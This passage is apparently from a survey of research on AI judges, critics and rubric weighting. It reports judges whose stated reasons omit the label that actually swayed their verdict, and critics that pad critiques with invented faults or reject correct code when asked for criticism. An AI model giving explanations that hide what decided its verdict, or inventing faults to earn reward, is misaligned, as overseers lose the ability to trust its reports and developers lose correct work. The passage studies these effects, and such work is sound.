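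### Reasons that omit the deciding cue

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether judges mention a trivial cue in their explanations when it decides their verdict. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash had to pick a winner and give a brief reason for each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added a label to each text, such as a statement that it was written in 2025 or in 1950, and then swapped the labels while leaving the texts in place.

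| Judge and task | First text wins when labelled 2025 | First text wins when labelled 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, factual answers | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, stories | 77% | 73% |

Labels about the author also affected the judges' choices. Gemini picked the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. With factual answers, GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as coming from an expert and the second as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped.

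The judges gave about 3,400 explanations and never mentioned a label in any of them. They cited qualities such as clarity or completeness instead. Most of these explanations may be fair, because most verdicts did not change when the labels were swapped. But when a verdict did change with the label, the explanation left out the label's effect on the result.

The experiment did not match the answers in each pair for quality, so it doesn't show that labels matter most when answers are equally good. A date can also be relevant to a factual question, since an answer from 1950 may be outdated. That justification is weaker for a story, and a judge that had a good reason to rely on the date could have stated that reason.

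Other cues have similar effects. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve biases in LLM judges. One is distraction by irrelevant facts, illustrated with a note that one answer's author loves pasta. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that wordiness and a confident tone changed both verdicts and explanations. The judge's verdicts and reasons were more stable when it had to write down evidence from the texts before choosing and could not make edits afterwards.

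Explanations sometimes reveal the cue. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, judges that preferred an answer with added citations nearly always mentioned its sources, often calling the answer better supported or easier to verify. Someone reading the explanations would have noticed that preference, but not the one for newer texts.

### The same problem in people

People also find reasons to choose between identical things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had influenced them.

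Ben Newell and David Shanks challenged the usual interpretation in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). They argued that position may have worked indirectly, through the order in which people examined the stockings. If a shopper looked from left to right and the latest pair seemed slightly better, the choice did depend on perceived quality, even though the shopper's judgment of quality was mistaken. People also do not always favour the right. Nicholas Christenfeld found in *Choices from Identical Options* (1995) that they tended to take items from the middle of a row. The direction of the effect depends on the situation, as it does with LLM judges.

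Christina Brown and Gregory Carpenter argued in *Why Is the Trivial Important?* (2000) that people use a trivial feature when the important ones don't settle a choice, because it gives them a reason to pick something. In their experiments, the same feature could count for or against a product, depending on the alternatives, which suggests that people were using it to reach a decision and did not simply like it. However, Tom Meyvis and Chris Janiszewski (2002) found that irrelevant details about a product weakened people's belief in its main benefit.

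Comparing options side by side can make a small difference seem more important than it is. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang asked people to imagine selling copies of their own book of poems. People who compared several outcomes expected to be noticeably happier with 240 sales than with 160 or 80. Among people who considered only one outcome, expected happiness differed little between these numbers, although it was clearly lower for no sales. Anvari and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments and again found support for the effect. The people comparing outcomes exaggerated real differences in sales rather than inventing new ones.

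Side-by-side comparison can also reveal differences that separate scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two-thirds of pairs tied. It then compared 3,662 of the tied pairs side by side, all of which differed in quality according to a reference standard. It could call a tie but named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and it chose correctly in 78.5% of them. Many of the original ties were therefore due to coarse scoring. The result does not show how often GPT-5 would have named a winner between equal answers, or whether the differences were large enough to matter.

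These experiments show that asking people or LLM judges to choose can be enough to make a trivial factor decisive, even though nobody had trained them to spread their scores. They don't show whether a judge rewarded for separating answers would learn to look for such factors.

### What it costs to allow ties

People declare ties more often when the candidates are close. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median share of ties between two models on Chatbot Arena was 11.4%, but 21.1% for closely matched models. Language models also often express indifference when they can. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models answered questions about their values and chose "equal preference" or "depends" at least 48% of the time, which a forced choice between two answers would have hidden.

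But a judge that calls ties too readily will miss real differences. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, its rate of false preferences fell from 0.258 to 0 on pairs whose answers met the same requirements. On pairs where one answer met one more requirement than the other, though, the rate at which it picked the better answer fell from 0.940 to 0.500, because it called more ties. In the first version of the study, from June 2026, they claimed that strictness had not reduced the judge's ability to tell answers apart. They withdrew that claim in the revised version, since two prompts are too few to show whether the judge had a higher threshold for stating a preference or had become worse at perceiving differences.

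The cost was smaller for newer models. The researchers also compared a neutral prompt with a strict one on pairs where a benchmark identified the better answer. Each row of the table covers 204 verdicts:

| Judge | Prompt | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |
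| Qwen3.8 | neutral | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | strict | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 177 | 15 | 12 |

With Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt prevented 19 wrong choices but added 66 ties. (One of the model's strict verdicts was unreadable.) On these pairs, that trade is worthwhile only if a tie is less than about 28% as bad as a wrong choice. The other three models made slightly more wrong choices with the strict prompt, so it didn't help them here.

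Zhao and colleagues found a similar drawback when they told judges to ignore citations. Their stricter prompts removed the preference for added citations, but also affected judgments on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same conclusion and one omitted a necessary step. Two human annotators agreed on the more complete answer in 91 of these pairs. With an ordinary prompt, all three commercial judges picked the more complete answer at least 99% of the time. With a stricter prompt, Claude picked it 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%, even though the prompt explicitly allowed them to use completeness as a tie-breaker. GPT-5.5 stayed at 99%.

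Splitting the task in two avoided most of this loss. One call to the judge removed the citation styling and recorded each answer's claims, reasoning and missing support. A second call compared these records. The judges then picked the more complete answer at least 97% of the time and still called ties when only the citations differed. This method cost five to six times as much as a single call. Much of its success may also be due to the first call, which had already noted what was missing.

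Adding an "equal" option did not by itself make the judges in Zarei and colleagues' study more consistent. When shown a pair in both orders, the judges picked the same slot twice less often, but they now often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. When both kinds of disagreement are counted, consistency worsened in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used the option, yet in the layout that put the article first, the share of pairs on which it disagreed with itself rose from 53% to 70%.

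The researchers got better results by having judges assess four criteria separately and write notes on each summary before comparing the summaries. With both the notes and the "equal" option, disagreements fell by 44% to 65% compared with separate criteria alone. But the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie both times in more than half. Without human ratings, it's impossible to say how many of those ties were correct.

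Developers can also create ties by combining verdicts from both orders. If a judge votes twice in each order and always picks the answer in the same position, each answer gets two votes. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found that reducing the randomness of a Qwen judge's output made its individual votes more repeatable but produced more of these ties. The estimated effect on accuracy differed by almost 10 percentage points depending on whether they left the ties undecided or settled them with a coin toss.

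## Critics asked to find faults

A critic is an evaluator, often a language model, that lists the faults in an answer. Critics catch serious errors that people miss. But an evaluator that considers two answers equal can still separate them if asked to look harder for faults, because almost any answer has something to criticize and two answers will rarely have the same number of faults listed. If a critic earns credit for each important fault and loses nothing for false or trivial ones, its best strategy is to list every fault it can come up with.

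Precision is the share of the listed faults that are real and important. Recall is the share of the real and important faults that the critic lists. Suppose an answer has six such faults and a critic suspects 20. It has a 75% chance of being right about each of the first four, a one-in-three chance for each of the next six, and a 10% chance for each of the last ten. On average, the results are:

| Faults listed | Real and important | False or trivial | Precision | Recall | Score with no charge | Score if each false or trivial fault costs 1 |
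|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 likeliest | 3 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| The 10 likeliest | 5 | 5 | 50% | 83% | 5 | 0 |
| All 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% | 100% | 6 | −8 |

If a critic gains 1 point for each important fault it lists and loses *c* points for each false or trivial one, then listing a suspected fault that has a probability *q* of being real and important changes the expected score by *q* − (1 − *q*)*c*. This is positive when *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Every suspicion, however unlikely, is worth listing if there is no penalty, but a penalty of 1 point makes only those with *q* above 1/2 worth listing.

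Tests with planted errors often measure only recall. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into published papers and counted how often an AI reviewer found them. A single prompt found 43%, and a system with several stages found 64%. This measure doesn't count the reviews' other complaints, so listing more faults could raise the score.

### CriticGPT

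OpenAI ran into this trade-off when it trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that criticized code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then compared four critiques of it. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any severe problems, contained any nitpicks and contained any fake problems. They also ranked the critiques overall, and were told to favour ones that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ranking and trained CriticGPT against that model. Nitpicks therefore lowered CriticGPT's reward, but only through their effect on the overall ranking.

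CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than human contractors. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it produced far more nitpicks and invented bugs than people did, although fewer than ChatGPT. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs.

In one example, the user asked for a function that would open files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the path began with those characters, which would also allow files from a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT identified this security hole. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, though the user had not asked to write to them.

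To control the trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search. The method forces the model to begin a new comment by quoting part of the code, generates four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats. From the 28 critiques this produces, it chooses the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

An extra comment is worth including if it lowers the reward model's score by less than the bonus for adding it. Four bonus sizes gave averages of two, three, four and five comments. Larger bonuses made the critiques more comprehensive but added more spurious claims, and the researchers did not know which balance would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

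Penalizing nitpicks is also difficult because people disagree about what counts as one. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught a specified bug than about whether it contained nitpicks.

Later critics have become better at finding important faults. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the evidence for it was sufficient. On a composite of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant.

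This may be partly because the AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, compared with 8.8 for the human reviewers, so they had to leave out their weaker points. Even so, Kim and colleagues attribute most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses, one of which is being too critical of minor issues.

### Correct code that models reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how the demand for criticism affects a verdict. They collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked five models whether each program met its written requirement. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and a second also asked for an explanation. A third asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table compares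 the first and third prompts on MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks:

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 87.9% | 3.7% | about 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
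| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

The fuller prompt made every model stricter. GPT-4o rejected 267 more correct programs and accepted at most 19 fewer buggy ones.

Asking for more criticism made the models stricter but worse at telling good code from bad, as measured by the share of correct programs they accepted minus the share of buggy ones. For GPT-4o, this gap shrank from 60 percentage points to 12. It shrank for all five models on all three sets of tasks. On the smallest set, Llama accepted a larger share of the buggy programs (30%) than of the correct ones (22.5%).

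Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. GPT-4o and Llama rejected many more correct programs, but Mistral rejected fewer on all three sets. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because a brief requirement can allow several behaviours and the reference program shows only one of them.

A critic can also get credit for reporting a false fault if its verdict happens to be right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy program under the most detailed prompt, its explanation had the right type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the task set.

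Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses the model's own fix to test its complaint. When a model rejects a program and offers a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four possible outcomes:

- If both versions pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the program.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also accepts the program.
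- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and asks the model again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced wrong rejections from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 54.8% to 16.3% on another set, HumanEval. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by no more than 2.5 percentage points for any model. However, the filter relies on the benchmark's tests. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary code review, where tests are often incomplete or missing, and a reviewer who had such tests could simply run them.

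### False faults and trivial ones

Most of the models' mistaken objections to correct code were false rather than trivial. Of the 4,190 that Jin and Chen classified, about 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, 14% added a requirement that nobody had stated, 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as counting one item too many, and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about speed, readability or numerical precision were rare. This may be because the models were asked only whether the code met its requirement, which gave them little reason to reject it for its style.

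Trivial comments can outnumber false ones when the task is more open. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had experts classify nearly 6,000 comments that six models had written on school pupils' faulty programs. About 8% of the comments were invalid because the advice was wrong or referred to code that did not exist. Another 13% suggested improvements to code quality, and 2% gave redundant information. The experts counted both groups as valid. Advice about quality may help a learner, but it doesn't explain why the program fails. A critic penalized only for invalid comments could add any number of quality suggestions and redundant comments without penalty.

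False faults and trivial faults need different remedies, because checking the facts can expose a false fault but won't rule out a trivial one that is true. Jin and Chen's filter does dismiss complaints about style, because the program behaves the same after the fix. For the same reason, it could dismiss a justified warning that the code will be hard to maintain.

### How authors and developers respond

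The largest field test of AI criticism took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference that gave each of 22,977 submissions one labelled AI review. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organizers, who rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They scored 0.22 points worse for making technical errors of their own and 0.38 points worse for overemphasizing minor issues. Nitpicking was also among the five most common complaints in the written comments. Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI, so their expectations may have influenced the ratings.

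One way to judge a code review comment is by whether the developer changes the code in response. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined which comments on GitHub led to changes. Both human and AI comments did so more often when they consisted mostly of code, perhaps because developers could copy it. Comments on the work of experienced contributors led to changes less often. Among AI comments, those about error handling and documentation were more likely to lead to changes. These patterns suggest that the share of comments developers act on partly measures how easy the changes are, since a developer may fix a trivial fault that takes ten seconds and postpone an important one that would take a week.

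### Stock criticisms in reviews of papers

A reviewer can fault almost any paper for not comparing its method with one more alternative. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses that reviewers mentioned into 14 themes. Complaints about weak comparison with existing methods were particularly common in reviews by language models, while human reviewers often raised the cost of computing. The two groups still shared several major themes.

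Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared human and AI reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference. A typical GPT-5 review raised 36 separate points, including strengths, and a typical human review raised 11. GPT-5 attached a recommendation to every weakness, while human reviewers did so for 69%. The AI reviews more often asked for extra experiments or analyses, while the human reviews more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text. Extra experiments and analyses take almost no effort to request but may take a paper's authors weeks to complete.

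GPT-5's long lists of weaknesses covered 46% of the human concerns that a language model had classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of those classed as minor. But when Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the number of weaknesses in an average human review, GPT-5 covered about as many human concerns as another human reviewer did, so its advantage in recall came largely from listing more. In an earlier study of a weaker model, *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) found Gemini's critiques of information systems articles self-consistent but "hardly insightful".

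Reviews of the same paper are also becoming more alike. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they shared by the number in the shorter list. The average overlap rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027, while the number of new problems a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Across both conferences, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Rewriting old human reviews with a language model raised the overlap by less than a point, so a shared writing style explains only part of the difference.

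Kim and colleagues found an overlap of 21% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3% between pairs of human reviewers. Agreement between AI critics is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people. The overlap doesn't prove that the criticisms are trivial, because two careful reviewers may notice the same fatal flaw. Gusev also cites a finding by Ghosh and colleagues that AI reviewers draw more than half of their criticisms from the appendix. Appendices usually contain supporting detail, although they may also contain a serious error in a proof.

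### Judges that find too few faults

Many judges have the opposite problem and accept almost everything. Jain and colleagues asked 14 models whether comments on the pupils' programs were valid. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. The comments were criticisms, so such a judge would catch few of the invalid ones from a critic that lists too many faults.

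Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14 models. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any model. Suppose 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, close to the real proportion. Gemini would reject about 40 invalid comments and 150 valid ones, so almost four-fifths of its rejections would be mistakes. A judge that accepted 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones would reject 19 invalid comments and 37 valid ones. Rejecting a comment if at least four of the 14 models objected was a more selective approach. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

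A critic can list many faults and still be lenient. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 raised about three times as many concerns as human reviewers, but its average score for the papers was 6.8, while theirs was 4.3. Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave averages of 7.9 and scored rejected papers almost as highly as accepted ones.

There is a good case for asking some judges to be stricter. With Jin and Chen's fullest prompt, most models accepted fewer buggy programs. CriticGPT also found real flaws in ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem in one of these answers, contractors who reviewed the answer with its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is not exact, because the 24% covers only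 answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

Stricter instructions can also spread out scores without making them more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had the model GPT-OSS score four models' explanations of their sentiment classifications, including its own. With an ordinary prompt, average scores for coherence ranged only from 4.84 to 4.89 out of 5. After Overton added three instructions to be a harsh but fair critic, they ranged from 3.63 to 4.50. GPT-OSS's own explanations now came last, below those of Gemma 3, which Overton had included as an underperforming model. The harsh scores might be right, since a model can classify texts well and explain its choices badly. But Overton did not compare them with human ratings, so the test does not show whether they were more accurate.

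### When real problems become rare

People tend to widen their idea of a problem as problems become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Participants for whom the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it. Participants also came to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless research proposals as unethical when unethical ones became rare.

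Later work has found the effect elsewhere, but has also found limits to it. Sean Devine and colleagues (2022) showed young women a growing share of thin bodies, and the women became more likely to judge other bodies overweight. Levari (2022) argued that the effect arises because people judge each item against the range and frequency of the others they have seen. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues compared these experiments with visual searches, in which people usually miss more targets when targets are rare. They found that as targets became rarer, people called more doubtful items targets if they got no feedback, but fewer if they learned after each decision whether they had been right.

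A human critic who checks a steadily improving set of answers without feedback might therefore start to treat minor flaws as serious ones. The experiments do not show that language models behave this way. A model that judges each answer in a separate conversation cannot see how common faults were in earlier answers, so the effect could arise in a model only through training or when it sees several answers together.

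### Testing each alleged fault

Some alleged faults can be tested statistically. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, do this for criticisms of statistical models, such as a formula that predicts the level of radon gas in a house. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the data and the statistical model, and writes short programs that calculate quantities the statistical model may get wrong. One example is the difference in variability between basements and first floors.
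2. The system uses the statistical model to simulate many data sets and calculates each quantity in all of them.
3. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets in which the quantity is at least as large as in the real data.
4. The system adjusts the p-values for the number of quantities tested and keeps only the discrepancies that are still significant.

The last step corrects for the number of complaints the critic makes. If a statistical model is perfect and a critic makes 24 independent complaints, there is a 71% chance that at least one passes a significance threshold of 0.05. The correction lowers the threshold for each complaint to about 0.002, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. In the researchers' simulations, the rate of false alarms closely followed the threshold they had set.

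In a test with artificial radon data, the researchers left out the floor on which each measurement was taken. The system reduced 20 criticisms to five, four of which identified the missing variable. The fifth, that the formula failed to capture the range of radon levels, was true but gave no hint of the cause, and a language model that used it to revise the formula added irrelevant variables. On real data, revisions based on the system's criticisms improved the original statistical model by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases.

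This method filters out discrepancies caused by chance, but it can leave in trivial ones. As with significance tests that compare search engines or chatbots, enough data will make even a tiny discrepancy statistically significant, and with too little data, a dangerous one can go undetected. Whether a discrepancy matters depends on what people use the predictions for.

Most criticism of written answers can't be tested this way. Nobody can simulate the range of answers a faultless adviser would give to a question about chest pain, so a complaint about an answer's tone can't be checked against that range.

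## Keeping criteria tied to importance

Scores show how much candidates differ on a criterion, but not how much the criterion matters. A developer has to learn that from another source, such as experts, the people who will use the answers, or the consequences of doing well or badly on it.

### Asking a panel what is essential

In 1975 the industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a way to express experts' opinions of a test question as a number. Each member of a panel decides whether the question is essential. Its content validity ratio is then:

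content validity ratio = (number of "essential" votes − half the panel) / half the panel

The ratio is 1 if every expert considers the question essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. In the earlier example of 20 answers about a medicine, suppose that 9 of 10 doctors call the right dose essential, 4 call advice on follow-up essential and none call headings essential. The ratios are then 0.8, −0.2 and −1. They would be the same even if all 20 answers gave the right dose, because the formula doesn't use the candidates' scores.

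A small panel can produce a high ratio by luck. If five experts voted at random, at least four of them would call a criterion essential about 19% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.6 or more.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the ratio to check 60 weighted rubrics that human experts had written for office work and command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 served as the panel, inventing five experts for each task and voting as each of them. For a task about heart patients in ambulances, the invented experts included a cardiologist and a paramedic.

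The first check, ordering calibration, is the rank correlation between the criteria's weights and their content validity ratios. It averaged 0.195 across the 48 rubrics for which it could be calculated. In the other 12, all the criteria had the same ratio. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48, meaning that those rubrics tended to give more weight to criteria the panel thought less essential.

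Aich and colleagues conclude that the experts weighted these ten rubrics backwards. Chance could also explain much of the result. If every rubric had 20 criteria and a true correlation of 0.2, about a fifth would still show a negative correlation. Where the human experts disagreed with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 may have been wrong.

The second check, failure score retention, is the share of the full score that an answer keeps after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. It uses the essential criterion with the smallest weight, so it describes the worst case:

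failure score retention = 1 − smallest weight of an essential criterion / sum of all weights

For rubrics without negative weights, retention averaged 0.950, so an answer could fail a criterion the panel called essential and still score 95%. Better weights can't always prevent this. If a rubric has 20 essential criteria, at least one must carry 5% of the weight or less, so retention is at least 95% however the developer sets the weights.

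Aich and colleagues also deliberately damaged rubrics to see which quality measures would change. When they moved weight from essential criteria to others without changing the wording, 16 of 17 measures stayed the same because they do not use the weights. A developer can therefore confirm that every criterion is relevant and still have a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

Measures of importance also have loopholes. Merging several criteria into one made a rubric harder to apply but raised its average relevance, because a broad criterion covers more of the task. A rubric writer rewarded for average relevance would probably learn to write a few overly broad criteria.

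### Asking what an improvement is worth

"How important is purity?" is hard to answer without knowing how much purity differs between the options. Swing weighting, which Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards described in *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986), therefore asks about a specific change:

1. Imagine an option that is the worst on every criterion.
2. Choose the one criterion you would most like to raise from its worst level to its best, and give that improvement 100 points.
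3. Give the same improvement on each other criterion a number of points relative to the first.
4. Divide each number by the total to get the weights.

The hospital in the earlier example was choosing between drug suppliers with purities of 98% to 99% and delivery ratings of 2 to 8 out of 10. If the extra impurity is harmless, the hospital might give 100 points to delivery and 5 to purity, so purity gets about 5% of the weight. If the impurity is toxic, the hospital might give 100 points to purity and 10 to delivery, so purity gets about 91%. Entropy weighting and CRITIC would each give purity the same weight whether the impurity is harmless or toxic.

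Swing weighting can still neglect an essential criterion if people define the worst and best levels by the options in front of them. If all the suppliers' products are equally pure, there is no improvement to value, so purity gets no weight, just as it would with a formula based on variance. Decision analysts can avoid this by fixing the range in advance, from the worst plausible level to the best. For a yes-or-no criterion, people then judge how much better it is to meet the criterion than to fail it, even if every current option meets it.

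Medicine has a related idea for deciding when a difference in scores is large enough to matter. In *Measurement of Health Status* (1989), Roman Jaeschke, Joel Singer and Gordon Guyatt defined the minimal clinically important difference as the smallest change in a score that patients regard as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, provided the side effects and cost were acceptable. For people with heart and lung disease, they compared changes in questionnaire scores with the patients' own reports of feeling better or worse. A small but noticeable change was about half a point per question on a seven-point scale.

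An AI developer could likewise ask doctors how far apart two answers' scores must be before they would care which one a patient received, and treat smaller differences as ties. In GRPO, the developer has to do this before dividing by the standard deviation, which would otherwise enlarge those differences.

A threshold on the total score depends on sensible weights. If using headings and giving the right dose earn one point each, no threshold can ignore a difference in headings and still count a difference in dose. A single threshold is also set for a typical patient, and some patients may value an improvement that most would not notice.

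### Comparing criteria two at a time

Few developers can convene a panel for every prompt, so many ask a language model to set the weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues argue in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) that models do this poorly when they weigh all the criteria at once. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, has the model judge only which of two criteria matters more for a given prompt.

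The model compares each pair of criteria twice, with the order swapped. If it chooses the same criterion both times, the method records that this criterion is α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number greater than 1. If the two verdicts differ, or the model considers neither criterion more important, the method records a 1. With α set to 3 and the expected verdicts, the 20-answer example gives this matrix:

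| | Right dose | Follow-up | Headings | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Follow-up | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Headings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.14 |

The weights come from the leading eigenvector, by a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. If the comparisons agreed perfectly, each entry would be the ratio of two weights, *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ. Multiplying a row of the matrix by the list of weights would then give:

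(*w*ᵢ/*w*₁)*w*₁ + (*w*ᵢ/*w*₂)*w*₂ + … + (*w*ᵢ/*w*ₖ)*w*ₖ = *Kwᵢ*

Here *K* is the number of criteria. The weights are therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue λ = *K*. The earlier example showed that the leading eigenvector of a covariance matrix gives the greatest spread. This matrix contains judgments of importance and no scores, so its leading eigenvector gives the dose the most weight.

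If the comparisons conflict, λ is greater than *K*, and the size of the excess measures the conflict:

consistency ratio = [(λ − *K*) / (*K* − 1)] / average value of (λ − *K*) / (*K* − 1) for random matrices

In the example, λ is 3.14 and the ratio is about 0.12. The ratio is above zero even though the ranking is sensible, because the fixed value of α makes the dose three times as important as headings, while the other two comparisons imply nine times. If the model had instead preferred the dose to follow-up, follow-up to headings and headings to the dose, λ would be 4.33, the ratio would be about 1.15 and all three weights would be equal. When the ratio is above a chosen limit, the method shows the model its earlier verdicts and reasons and has it compare every pair again. The method keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent than the old one.

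Yang and colleagues tested several ways of weighting on six sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The criteria and the verdicts on them were the same for every method. The table gives the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher, with ties counting as half right:

| Test set | Equal weights | Model sets all weights at once | Correction for correlated criteria | Pairwise importance |
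|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Pairwise importance did best on every set and improved on equal weights by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Setting all the weights at once gained only 0.2 points. The correction for correlated criteria from Shen, Qiu and colleagues, which ignores importance, gained 1.7 points, so most of the improvement over equal weights could be achieved without judging importance.

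The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency limit separately for each test set. The choice of α doesn't seem to have been critical, since on the four sets where they varied it, every value they tried from 2 upwards gave a higher average than the best rival.

They then trained three small models with GRPO, using the rubric scores as rewards. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, the win rates were:

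| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

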